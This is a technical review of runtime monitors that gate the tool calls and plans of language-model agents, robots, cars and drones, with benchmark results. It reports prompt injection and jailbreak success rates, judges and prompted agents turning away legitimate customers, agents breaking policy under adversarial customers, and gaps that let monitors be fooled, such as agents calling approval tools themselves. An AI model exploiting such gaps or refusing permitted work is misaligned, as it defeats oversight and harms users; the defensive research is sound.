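AgentSpec intercepts the agent at three points: before an action, after its result arrives, and when the agent finishes. The refund request triggers the rule, the function finds no approval for order 18, and `stop` ends the task. A rule can instead prompt the user, run a prescribed action, or send the problem back to the model to reconsider. Reconsideration is the weakest response because it relies on the model that proposed the refund to choose something better. Under Wang and colleagues' formal definition, AgentSpec applies each triggered rule once and the resulting action then runs, so a developer should make sure the rules also check the model's second choice.

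Agent-C works on the text of the call:

1. The model writes the name of the tool and then its arguments, one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C erases it and the model writes another.
2. When the call is complete, Agent-C looks up any stored data that the rule mentions and adds the call to the trace.
3. It asks Z3, a widely used solver, whether any continuation of this trace could satisfy the specification.
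4. If the solver finds one, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C erases the call back to the tool's name and the model writes a new one.
5. After a set number of failures, Agent-C gives up and adds an error message to the model's prompt.

For order 18, the solver finds no earlier approval, and no later event can supply one. Step 3 uses the same test as the LTL3 verdict "violated", except that Agent-C considers only finite continuations. If the solver can't decide, Agent-C discards the call, so it fails closed.

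To erase part of a call, Agent-C needs the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, or fragment of text, and commercial providers don't reveal all of these probabilities. With Claude and GPT-5, Agent-C therefore works like an ordinary gate with retries. It waits for a finished call, checks it, and prompts the model again from the start if the check fails.

ContrAgent runs its tests on the proposed call and updates each contract. If a guarantee or an assumption has permanently failed, ContrAgent blocks the call and removes it from the trace, so one premature request doesn't block every later refund. The agent receives an explanation, such as "the action issue_refund was rejected: call check_policy first", and can then obtain the approval and try again.

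ContrAgent's software stores the part of each formula that the agent still has to satisfy and rewrites it after every event, instead of building the full automata. This keeps the work per call independent of the length of the trace. However, the software may detect a violation later than the earliest possible event, so for some formulas it could let through a call that makes a violation inevitable.

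The three systems also differ in how they handle the rule that a confirmation must follow every refund. An AgentSpec rule triggered by the end of the task could send the confirmation itself, much as an edit automaton inserts an action. ContrAgent reminds the agent and records a failure if the session ends without a confirmation. Agent-C ends such a session with an error status, and its proof that finished runs obey the specification covers only runs that end without an error status.

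Agent-C should also avoid the dead end with the card file. If the agent tries to open the file while a confirmation is outstanding, no continuation satisfies both rules, and the solver can detect this. ContrAgent would allow the call, because it updates each contract separately and opening the file breaks neither. Agent-C still offers less than a shield, because it doesn't check whether the agent can carry out a continuation that satisfies the rules if, for example, the mail server fails.

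### AgentSpec with risky code, household robots and cars

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three settings, with rules they wrote from each benchmark's description of the risks or took from earlier work.

AgentSpec tested its rules for code on RedCode-Exec, a set of 750 instructions covering 25 kinds of risky program, and reports that they detected the risk in over 90% of cases. The agent refused many instructions but tried to run a program for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of those, or 79%. In two categories the rules flagged nothing because the agent had left out the flaw it was told to include. Without these two categories the rate is 91%, which seems to be the basis for the claim. Most of the remaining misses were among the 25 programs with side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak secrets through clues such as timing. The rules flagged three of these programs.

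The researchers then inspected the 333 flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless and allowed those to run. By their judgement, about one alarm in six was false. They had set the rules to refer flagged programs to a person rather than stop them, which suits a check with that error rate.

The household tests used SafeAgentBench, in which a simulated robot receives instructions such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without AgentSpec, the robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions, depending on the category. With AgentSpec it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%. One rule accounted for 96 of the 250 hazardous cases. It lets the robot pour liquid only onto listed objects, such as houseplants. The rule is cautious by design, since it also blocks pouring onto harmless objects that nobody thought to list.

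In the driving tests, a simulated car obeyed the law in every run of eight scenarios where it had previously broken a traffic law, crashed or become stuck. But the rules came from FixDrive, an earlier project that developed them for these same scenarios. The result shows that AgentSpec can carry out good driving rules, but it doesn't show that the rules would work in other scenarios.

### What "100% conformance" means

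Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of customer-service conversations in which a second model plays the customer. It has 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline, and each business has a written policy. They report that Agent-C raised conformance to these policies from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5.

Those starting figures combine the ordinary tasks with 34 extra ones in which the customer tries to get something forbidden. The figures for the ordinary tasks alone are below.

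| Model and tasks | Conformance, without → with Agent-C | Tasks completed within the policy, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
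| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |

The last column counts only tasks that the agent finished without violating the policy. Part of the rise could therefore come from tasks that the unguarded agent also finished, but with a violation. Even so, the gate did not reduce the number of tasks completed without a violation for any model in the table, and the weakest model gained most.

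Agent-C had a larger effect on Claude when requests were forbidden. Without it, Claude followed the policy in only 24% of the shop's 17 adversarial tasks and carried out the harmful goal in 29%. In one task, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude tried to issue it, although the prompt required refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

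Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C releases only calls consistent with its specification, so its score of 100% mainly confirms that the software does what the proof describes. The score can't show that the specification captures the policy. For example, their refund rule accepts a refund if the payment method matches the original or if its identifier contains the text "gift_card". The policy requires an existing card in the customer's account, which the formula doesn't check, so another part of the system would have to.

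Labelling causes a similar problem. Some τ-bench policies require the customer's explicit consent before an action, so Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, to record this consent in the trace. If the model calls the tool without asking the customer, the trace still satisfies the rule, which is the weakness Ferrando warned of.

A formal specification can also include rules that no one cares about. Xiao and colleagues used ContrAgent to score recorded runs from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench with three customer-service domains. Claude 3.7 reached the correct outcome on all four attempts for 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but it completed no task four times without breaking a rule. Nearly every successful run broke the same rule, which forbids messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Leaving that rule out raised the share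 of tasks completed four times without a violation from zero to between 19% and 59%.

In Kamath and colleagues' tests on three open models, Agent-C also achieved higher conformance than AgentSpec, which averaged 82%. They wrote the AgentSpec rules for these tests themselves, and because an AgentSpec check can be any Python function, its score depends heavily on who writes the functions. On the airline tasks, the larger Qwen model completed slightly more with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%). Kamath and colleagues did not test AgentSpec with Claude or GPT-5.

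### Monitors compared with prompts and judges

Putting the policy in the prompt is much easier than writing formulas, so a monitor is worthwhile only if it works better than prompting. Xiao and colleagues compared the two approaches with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent on SOPBench, which gives an agent explicit operating procedures in seven domains, such as banking and hotels. The procedures permit some of the requested tasks and forbid others.

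| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The unguarded agent never saw the policy, so we can infer little about disobedience from its 32%. The prompted agent is a fairer comparison, and ContrAgent's advantage over it is mostly in permitted tasks. The prompted agent blocked nearly as many forbidden requests as ContrAgent did, but it also turned away over a third of the customers it should have served. This problem grew with the length of the procedure. Among permitted tasks with ten or more conditions, the prompted agent completed 18%, the judged agent 6%, and the agent with ContrAgent 100%.

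With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompted agent blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, down from 94%. ContrAgent still blocked 98%, since its verdicts don't depend on the agent's model, though the weaker agent completed only 68% of permitted tasks.

Some features of the experiment favour ContrAgent. SOPBench supplies its procedures as trees of conditions, which are easy to compile into formulas, whereas most companies write their policies in prose. The judge's 24% comes from one way of using a model as judge, and a stronger model might refuse fewer legitimate calls. Xiao and colleagues didn't test the prompt and the gate together, which is probably what a company would deploy. When they replayed SOPBench runs recorded from other models, the same contracts caught only about 75% of the violations.

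Judges can do well on other material, such as R-Judge, a set of 571 records of agent behavior, some of it unsafe. ContrAgent scored 91.8% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, against 74.4% for GPT-4o as judge. AgentAuditor, which gives a Gemini 2 judge a memory of earlier cases, scored higher than both. Most of the cases ContrAgent missed depended on meaning and could not be detected from the structure of a tool call.

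### Attacks hidden in tool results

AgentDojo tests agents against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded AgentDojo runs through ContrAgent and counted an attack as stopped if a contract would have blocked one of its calls. Across 22 models, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 18.0% to 5.3%.

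The contracts block an action when its target, such as the payee of a transfer, first appeared in a tool result and isn't on a list of legitimate targets. That list comes partly from the benchmark's reference answer to each task. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that came by email, the correct account number and the attacker's both first appear in tool results, and the monitor uses the reference answer to identify the correct one. A company has no reference answer for a new request, so its monitor would have to block many legitimate payments or allow some of the attacker's. The low rate of false alarms (0.8%) therefore probably wouldn't carry over to real use.

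For GPT-4o, Xiao and colleagues set their results beside AgentDojo's published figures for other defences.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Attack-free tasks completed | Delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 72.6% | none |
| Repeating the user's request in the prompt | 27.8% | 85.5% | longer prompt |
| ContrAgent | 11.1% | 71.8% | 0.16 ms |
| Classifier that detects injections | 8.0% | 41.9% | about 50 ms |
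| Model that removes unneeded tools | 6.8% | 71.8% | about 500 ms |
| ContrAgent, "trace-learned" | 0.8% | 72.6% | 0.16 ms |

Xiao and colleagues describe the last row as a diagnostic. Its contracts contain recipients and actions extracted from the same attacks used to score them, so the row doesn't show how well the contracts would stop new attacks. Among the other rows, the model that removes unneeded tools stopped more attacks than ContrAgent and completed just as many tasks, but took far longer. ContrAgent's completion rate is an estimate, because it comes from a replay, in which the agent can't respond to a block by trying something else.

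Two of the three authors are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose open-source runtime was the starting point for ContrAgent. No independent team has reproduced the figures yet, though the affiliations are no reason to reject them.

### Delay and cost

A formal check on a single call takes almost no time. AgentSpec's conditions took one to three milliseconds to evaluate, in tasks that lasted 10 to 25 seconds. ContrAgent's median check time on each of its four benchmarks was between 0.04 and 0.6 milliseconds, with up to 65 contracts loaded. Xiao and colleagues call this orders of magnitude faster than a model-based guard, which is plausible even though the delays they list for rival defences on AgentDojo are approximate.

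The difference over a whole task is smaller. On SOPBench, ContrAgent added 0.14 seconds per task and the judge added 1.34, about ten times as much. Each ContrAgent check takes only a tenth of a millisecond, so most of the 0.14 seconds is presumably the time the agent takes to read the rejection and choose another call.

Agent-C slowed the agent more than AgentSpec did. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary τ-bench task took 333 seconds without a guardrail, 409 with AgentSpec, 480 with Agent-C and 494 with DynaGuard, a separate model that judges each call against the policy. Agent-C was only slightly faster than DynaGuard, but it needed about 12 gigabytes less graphics memory. Some of the added time may have been useful work, since the agent completed more tasks with Agent-C than in the other setups.

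Retries also use more tokens with commercial models, because Agent-C can only rewrite whole calls with Claude or GPT-5, not erase part of one. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on a small Qwen model. On the shop tasks, rewriting whole calls instead of erasing part of one raised the model's output from 359 to 600 tokens per run, and the share of tasks completed fell from 42% to 37%.

### Checking answers instead of actions

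A monitor can also check what a model writes. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RvLLM*, let an expert state rules such as

InRailway(x) → ¬ChewGum(x)

with an explanation of each term in plain English. A language model reads the text, lists the people and objects in it, and decides which terms are true of each. Ordinary logical inference then looks for contradictions. If it derives a new fact, the system asks the original model about that fact and checks whether the answer agrees. The rules have no temporal operators, so this is simpler than the monitors above, and it has the weakness they try to avoid, since a model does the labelling.

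Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could spot violations of Singapore's railway regulations in 304 short stories, all but 24 of which contained one. A research scientist spent three days encoding 31 of the 53 regulations for RvLLM. GPT-4.1 alone found 58% of the violations, and GPT-4.1 and RvLLM between them found 81%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, adding RvLLM raised the share found from 37% to 87%, but it also raised the share of violation-free stories wrongly flagged from zero to 17%. These false-alarm rates are rough because they are based on only 24 stories.

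### Results on newer models

All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. The strongest models tested with Agent-C were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and ContrAgent's live tests used only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite.

Gates may help less with better models. The sample of SOPBench recordings that Xiao and colleagues replayed contained 417 unsafe runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 14 by GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also made so few mistakes on ordinary shop tasks that Agent-C could gain at most seven percentage points. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested its own gates on τ²-bench and found no significant effect. Even if a model rarely errs by accident, a gate could remain useful when a customer sets out to cheat, as in the case where Claude tried to pay the PayPal account.

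*Soteria* (2026) compares a new enforcement system with AgentSpec, two other guardrails and an agent constrained only by the policy in its prompt. The tests use four models, including the 2026 models GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.6. The system's developers turned the benchmarks' policy documents into formal rules before the tests. While auditing the results, they found that they had encoded some policies wrongly and omitted others, and corrected the rules.

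## How do monitors constrain robots and vehicles directed by a language model?

A monitor can hold a refund payment until its check finishes, but a car keeps moving while its monitor computes. In physical systems, a language model usually chooses a plan or a manoeuvre every few seconds, and ordinary control software turns it into motion many times a second. Monitors that check plans are much like the gates on tool calls, while those that check motion come from control engineering.

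### What changes when actions are physical

A robot's monitor needs facts about the surroundings because they can determine whether a command is safe. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "move forward", which is safe in open space but not near a cliff or a person. At the refund desk, the supervisor's system supplies the label `approval`, but for a robot, software has to infer "a person is in the corridor" from camera images. If the software misses the person, the monitor can apply its rule correctly and still allow an unsafe command.

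Some propositions, such as "the robot has finished folding the cloth", are hard to define in terms of sensor readings. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) defines them using embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents an image. Its monitor identified the correct order of steps in four of five recorded robot episodes. This result is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

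Blocking an action can also be unsafe, as with the car in moving traffic, so the monitor needs a safe substitute. It has to choose the substitute within one control cycle, the interval between successive commands to the motors.

### Safety Chip masks steps that break a formula

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early monitor for robot plans. A person writes constraints in English, such as "you have to turn on coffee machine before picking up the book". GPT-4 translates them into LTL, an expert checks the formulas, and a tool combines them into one automaton.

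A planner, also based on GPT-4, proposes one step at a time. Safety Chip advances the automaton by that step and rejects the step if it would make an acceptable ending impossible. The planner then receives an explanation of the violation and tries again. Safety Chip also checks the planner's decision to finish. For example, if the robot has visited the hallway and must therefore visit the statue later, the planner can't end the task until the robot has visited the statue.

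Yang and colleagues tested the system on 20 tasks in VirtualHome, a household simulator, with one to five constraints at a time. In one set of tests, the constraints restricted only the order in which the robot visited rooms, while in the other they also covered handling objects.

| Planner | Rooms: completed | Rooms: no violation | Objects: completed | Objects: no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
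| No constraints given | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Constraints in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The last row mostly confirms that the automaton enforces its formulas, since the simulator supplied the truth value of every proposition. The row above it shows the effect of translation errors on both violations and unfinished tasks.

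They then ran two tasks on a Spot robot, with up to ten constraints each. With expert-checked formulas, Safety Chip had no violations and completed 98% of tasks. A planner with the constraints in its prompt completed as many tasks but avoided violations in only 34% of runs, and in none of the runs with more than five constraints. These tests assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures.

### RoboGuard writes the formulas for each scene

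Safety Chip requires someone to state constraints that name particular rooms and objects. A robot in an unfamiliar building has no such constraints. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which starts from general rules and derives specific ones as the robot explores.

1. Before deployment, the designer supplies the rules and a description of the robot's commands. The main experiments used three rules: respect privacy, don't harm anyone, and stay out of hazardous areas.
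2. Mapping software on the robot maintains a *world model*. This is a graph of regions the robot can drive to and objects it has recognised, with links showing which regions connect and which objects are accessible from each region.
3. A separate language model, the *root of trust*, reads the rules, the commands and the graph. It reasons through each rule step by step and writes temporal formulas for the present scene. It never receives the user's instructions, so a user who has manipulated the planner can't manipulate this model with the same prompt.
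4. RoboGuard joins the formulas with "and" into one specification, φ_safe. A synthesis module then compares the planner's proposal with φ_safe.

The atomic propositions pair a command with a place. If the map contains a construction area, the trusted model might write

G ¬goto(construction_area_1)

It can also write rules about time. To stop the robot from blocking an exit while still letting it drive past, a suitable formula is

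G (goto(exit) → F ¬goto(exit))

The synthesis module turns the proposed plan into a sequence of these propositions and runs it through an automaton for φ_safe. A plan that ends in an accepting state goes ahead unchanged. For other plans, Ravichandran and colleagues describe a method that changes the proposal as little as possible to satisfy φ_safe. For example, if a plan is to inspect a desk, enter the construction area and then inspect a door, the smallest repair would drop the middle step. However, their printed algorithm either accepts the whole plan or replaces it with φ_safe, and doesn't show how to keep the acceptable steps.

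### Where RoboGuard's proof stops

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the synthesis module always provides a plan that satisfies φ_safe, whatever the planner proposes. The proof treats both the plan and the specification as finite. As in finite-trace LTL, a plan therefore satisfies G ¬goto(construction_area_1) if that command appears nowhere in it.

The proof does not cover whether φ_safe forbids the right things, which depends on the trusted model and the map. In one demonstration, an attacker told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard generated no constraint and let the robot explore. Once the mapping software recognised a person, RoboGuard added a formula that stopped the robot from driving to that person's location. If the software had failed to recognise the person, RoboGuard would have had no formula to enforce.

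A further assumption is that restricting the robot's commands also restricts its motion. The `goto` command finds its own route, so a formula that forbids the construction area as a destination might not stop the robot from crossing it on the way to somewhere else.

### How often unsafe plans got through

In the simulated tests, Ravichandran and colleagues attacked a planner based on GPT-4o with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. They used 70 harmful requests, ten wordings each of seven behaviours such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into someone. They tried every request in three kinds of randomised environment, giving 210 trials per jailbreak.

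| How the attacker made the request | Unsafe, without RoboGuard | Unsafe, with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| In a fixed jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| With an automatically generated jailbreak | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| With a jailbreak adapted to RoboGuard | not applicable | 2.5% to 5.2% |

The range in the last row reflects how much the attacker knew. The highest figure is for an attacker with access to both the map and RoboGuard's formulas.

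On a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot, automatically generated jailbreaks succeeded in all 35 trials without RoboGuard and in none with it. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the better result than in simulation to the simulated scenes being harder. But a guardrail that fails 5% of the time has about a one in six chance of completing 35 independent trials without a failure, so the real-robot result doesn't show that RoboGuard is safer outside the simulator.

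RoboGuard didn't reduce the number of safe tasks completed in either setting. Those tasks were simple, such as inspecting a plant or counting chairs, so the result is weak evidence of how it would affect safe tasks that come close to breaking a rule.

The remaining failures came from missing or unsuitable formulas. Some tests required the trusted model to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In the office-building tests, removing the trusted model's step-by-step reasoning raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%, and also making its output more random raised the rate to 25.7%. The synthesis proof applied in all these cases, so RoboGuard's performance depends heavily on how well the trusted model interprets the scene.

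### A margin instead of a yes or no

Each RoboGuard check uses about 4,300 tokens and one model query. That may be acceptable for checking a plan, but it is far too slow for checking individual motor commands. A rule such as "don't go to that region" is also too coarse for a robot passing someone in a corridor. Rules about motion need to specify distances and times, which signal temporal logic can express.

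Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, explain how this logic also measures how strongly a signal satisfies or violates a formula. They call the measure *robustness*, and it works as a safety margin. Let d(t) be the distance in metres to the nearest person at time t. For the rule "always at least 2 metres from people", the margin is

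ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 2)

or the smallest distance minus 2. Suppose a robot passes someone and records distances of 5.0, 3.1, 2.4 and 2.9 metres. The smallest is 2.4, so the margin is 0.4 metres and the robot obeyed the rule. Had the third reading been 1.7, the margin would have been −0.3 metres, a violation.

Other operators work similarly. "Eventually" takes the largest value over time instead of the smallest, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "not" reverses the sign.

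The margin shows how much error the verdict can tolerate. If each distance reading may be wrong by up to 0.3 metres, the first robot still obeyed the rule at every reading, with at least 0.1 metres to spare. It may have come closer between readings, but with ten readings a second and a closing speed of at most 2 metres a second, the distance can dip by at most 0.1 metres, which is exactly the remaining margin.

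While the robot is moving, the monitor has only the smallest distance measured so far. Later readings can lower the margin but never raise it. A positive margin also doesn't show whether the robot can still avoid a violation, because that depends on its speed and brakes.

### Taking over while recovery is still possible

Control engineers have addressed that problem since the 1990s with the *Simplex architecture*, which pairs a high-performing but unverified controller with a simpler, trusted one. A decision module chooses between them at each control cycle. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it breaks no safety rule, and *recoverable* if the trusted controller can keep the system safe from then on. The decision module has to switch to the trusted controller while the state is still recoverable, which may be long before the system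 breaks any rule.

Take a car driven by a language model at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), with a person standing in the road ahead. The trusted controller brakes at b = 5 metres per second squared, so from speed v it needs

v² / (2b) = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

to stop. Under the 2-metre rule, the state is recoverable if the person is at least 42 metres away.

The decision module has to switch earlier than that, because the model keeps control until the next check. If checks happen every 0.1 seconds and the model could accelerate the car at 2 metres per second squared between them, the car could travel 2.0 metres and reach 20.2 metres a second before the next check. It would then need 40.8 metres to stop. The rule requires a further 2 metres, so the module must switch at any distance below 44.8 metres.

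| Distance to the person | Margin of the rule now | Final gap if the car brakes now | Final gap if it brakes one cycle later | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | +48 m | 10 m | 7.2 m | Model keeps control |
| 44 m | +42 m | 4 m | 1.2 m | Trusted controller brakes |
| 41 m | +39 m | 1 m | collision | Brake, but too late to keep the rule |

The rule's margin is still 39 metres in the last row, although a violation is already inevitable.

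These figures depend on the physical assumptions. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, the switching distance rises to about 86 metres. If the person walks towards the car at 1.5 metres per second, the decision module has to allow about 6 metres more than on the dry road. The recoverable region resembles a shield's winning region but is usually smaller, because it depends on what one particular fallback can do rather than what the best possible strategy could do.

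The fallback can be a maneuver instead of a stop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

Standard Simplex requires engineers to verify the trusted controller in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that requirement with checks made while the system runs. In designs of this kind, the monitor tests a proposed sequence of commands. If it can't establish in time that the sequence is safe, it carries out a stored sequence that has already passed the test. Mehmood and colleagues prove their architecture safe and demonstrate it on simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, whose neural-network controllers sometimes output unsafe commands.

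### Adjusting a robot arm's movements

Switching controllers stops whatever the model was doing, which is excessive if a robot arm only needs to move a little to one side. Many robot arms now use *vision-language-action models*, which take images and an instruction and output movements directly. Researchers often constrain these models with a filter based on a *control barrier function*, which limits how quickly the safety margin may shrink.

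For example, a robot whose software sets its speed directly might have a permitted closing speed, in metres per second, equal to its margin in metres. At 3 metres from a person, the margin under the 2-metre rule is 1 metre, so the robot may approach at 1 metre per second. At 2.1 metres, it may approach at only 0.1 metres per second. The filter searches for the smallest change to the model's command that respects this limit.

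Vision-language-action models often output several movements at once, and correcting each one separately can make a robot arm jerk back and forth. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) therefore uses a filter that adjusts the movements together, keeping them smooth and close to the model's original output. In one example, the unfiltered arm knocked over a bottle, while the filtered arm went around it and finished the task. When the filter can't satisfy every constraint, it allows violations at a penalty, so it reduces collisions but doesn't guarantee that none will happen.

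*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) also puts a filter outside an unchanged model. The filter intervenes based on the geometry of the work area. Both approaches need accurate positions for the objects they protect.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that safety filters can chatter, or switch rapidly between corrections, and argues for Simplex where onboard computing power is limited. Simplex's guarantee still depends on how accurately engineers have estimated the region from which the system can recover. Simplex takes over needlessly if they underestimate that region and too late if they overestimate it.

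### Driving with a model that answers late

A language model running in the cloud may take several seconds to choose a manoeuvre. *Steins;Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026) has the model choose a manoeuvre in advance and attach conditions to it. For example, the model might choose to stay in lane for four seconds, provided the gap ahead stays at least 12 metres and the time to collision at least 2 seconds. Fast software checks the conditions at every step. If one fails or the plan expires, the software switches to a fallback action and requests a new plan from the model.

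With GPT-5.4 mini in a highway simulator, one-second plans left the model about 3.1 seconds behind the traffic. Four-second plans removed the lag, and the average speed fell from 73 to 69 km/h. No collisions occurred in ten short runs at any plan length, so the experiment supports the claim about delay but can't show whether the checks prevent crashes. Ten collision-free runs out of ten are compatible with a true collision-free rate as low as 72%, according to Qiu and Schotten's interval.

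A badly chosen fallback can make driving worse. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) added an emergency brake to LMDrive, a driving system built on a language model, in the CARLA simulator. The brake came on whenever the time to collision fell below 2 seconds. The average driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for infractions, fell from 32.5 to 22.0 out of 100. False alarms made the car stop and restart until it got stuck, and its infraction score also worsened.

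The braking formula suggests one reason, which is that a fixed time threshold makes a car brake too early at low speeds and too late at high ones. Suppose the obstacle is stationary and the brakes slow the car at 5 metres per second squared. At 5 metres a second, the car needs 2.5 metres to stop, but a 2-second threshold makes it brake 10 metres away. At 20 metres a second, the threshold distance and the stopping distance are both 40 metres, which leaves no margin.

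The same project tested a Simplex monitor that checked whether the model's path matched the turn instruction and whether the car was stuck. The monitor never triggered in 96 simulated drives, yet adding it to the version with better scene descriptions lowered the average score from 40.5 to 35.7. The researchers attribute the drop to a fixed steering limit in the monitor's software, which cut short evasive manoeuvres. This explanation is plausible, although the confidence intervals for the two scores overlap slightly.

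Most of this work is still done in simulation, including AgentSpec's driving tests. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026), however, field-tested an onboard monitor that checks compliance with traffic-law requirements derived with a language model.

### Drones and the untrusted commander

*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a server called DroneServer that sits between the language model and the drone's autopilot. DroneServer checks every command against altitude and speed limits and a geofence, the boundary of the permitted flying area. The checks are written in ordinary code rather than temporal logic, but they sit at the same control boundary as the gates described earlier.

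In 110 simulated trials, the model was prompted to fly outside the geofence, but no drone left the permitted area. The checks took a median of 0.12 milliseconds over 80,551 calls, while a typical round trip took at least 200 milliseconds when a model issued the call. Models also flew real quadcopters through the same server, in a netted cage with a human safety pilot.

If position data is missing or out of date, DroneServer rejects commands to take off or fly to a new point, but still accepts commands to land, hold position or return. Blocking every command would leave a drone in flight with no way to recover.

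A monitor that is usually fast may occasionally miss a control cycle, so its timing needs evidence separate from any proof that its code is correct. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors flown on NASA Langley drones that warned of dangerous mode changes, such as entering autopilot without a GPS signal. It describes a proof that the generated code was correct, while randomised tests and measurement tools provided the evidence that the code's running time and memory use were bounded.

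Ramos Silva and Burke also wrote 29 adversarial test cases, and DroneServer handled all of them as intended. They caution that the people who built the checks also chose the attacks. In a harder test, the models had read malicious instructions. The altitude limit held, but some models completed the confirmation procedure for dangerous commands and cut the simulated drone's motors. The server had sent the confirmation code to the model it was meant to restrain. Ramos Silva and Burke leave confirmation through a separate channel for future work. The refund desk already has this in the form of a supervisor's approval.

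## What do these monitors miss, and what do they block by mistake?

Most of the monitors described so far enforced rules written for one benchmark or one vehicle. A company would probably prefer to start with a few general rules that suit any agent, but it would need to know how many attacks those rules catch and how often they interrupt legitimate work. Kekatos and colleagues measured both by replaying recorded agent runs through MonPoly, an established monitor for metric first-order temporal logic.

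### Five general rules on recorded runs

Each of the five rules requires an approval before a risky action. The risky actions are destroying something (deleting, cancelling), removing a protection, paying money, sending data out, and changing a device or its settings. The rule for destructive actions has the same form as the refund rule:

G ∀a (destructive(a) → O approved(a))

The labels come from tool names, so a tool with "delete" in its name counts as a destructive action and one with "confirm" counts as an approval. In one recording from STAC, the benchmark of harmless-looking calls that end in harm, the agent searches a database, reads from it, calls a tool named `confirm_for_deletion`, and deletes something. MonPoly raises no alarm because the `confirm_for_deletion` call is labeled as an approval, even though the agent made that call itself. This is a miss, since every STAC chain is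 an attack. The labels for these general rules also don't include what the approval was for, so any earlier approval in the same run satisfies the rule.

| Recordings | Harmful runs flagged | Acceptable runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | the benchmark has none |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o as agent | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

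The rules barely distinguished unsafe records from safe ones on R-Judge. On AgentDojo, they flagged between 48% and 92% of successful attacks and between 17% and 35% of benign runs, depending on which of 22 models the agent used.

### A temporal rule with no history to check

An approval rule depends on approvals being in the trace, and they almost never were. Kekatos and colleagues found explicit approvals in none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, in six STAC chains and in two R-Judge records. If approved(a) is never true, O approved(a) is never true either, and the rule reduces to

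G ∀a ¬destructive(a)

which forbids every destructive action. A list of forbidden words would give the same verdicts. The results therefore say little about temporal logic, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge this.

The effect is clearest in AgentDojo's banking tasks, where the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of benign runs, because attackers and customers both want the system to pay someone. In the travel tasks, which involve few payments or messages, the rules flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of benign runs.

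The same problem makes the timing results hard to interpret. In 52.4% of successful AgentDojo attacks, an alarm came early enough to prevent the final harmful call. But some of those alarms may have been about a payment or message that the user had requested, not the attack.

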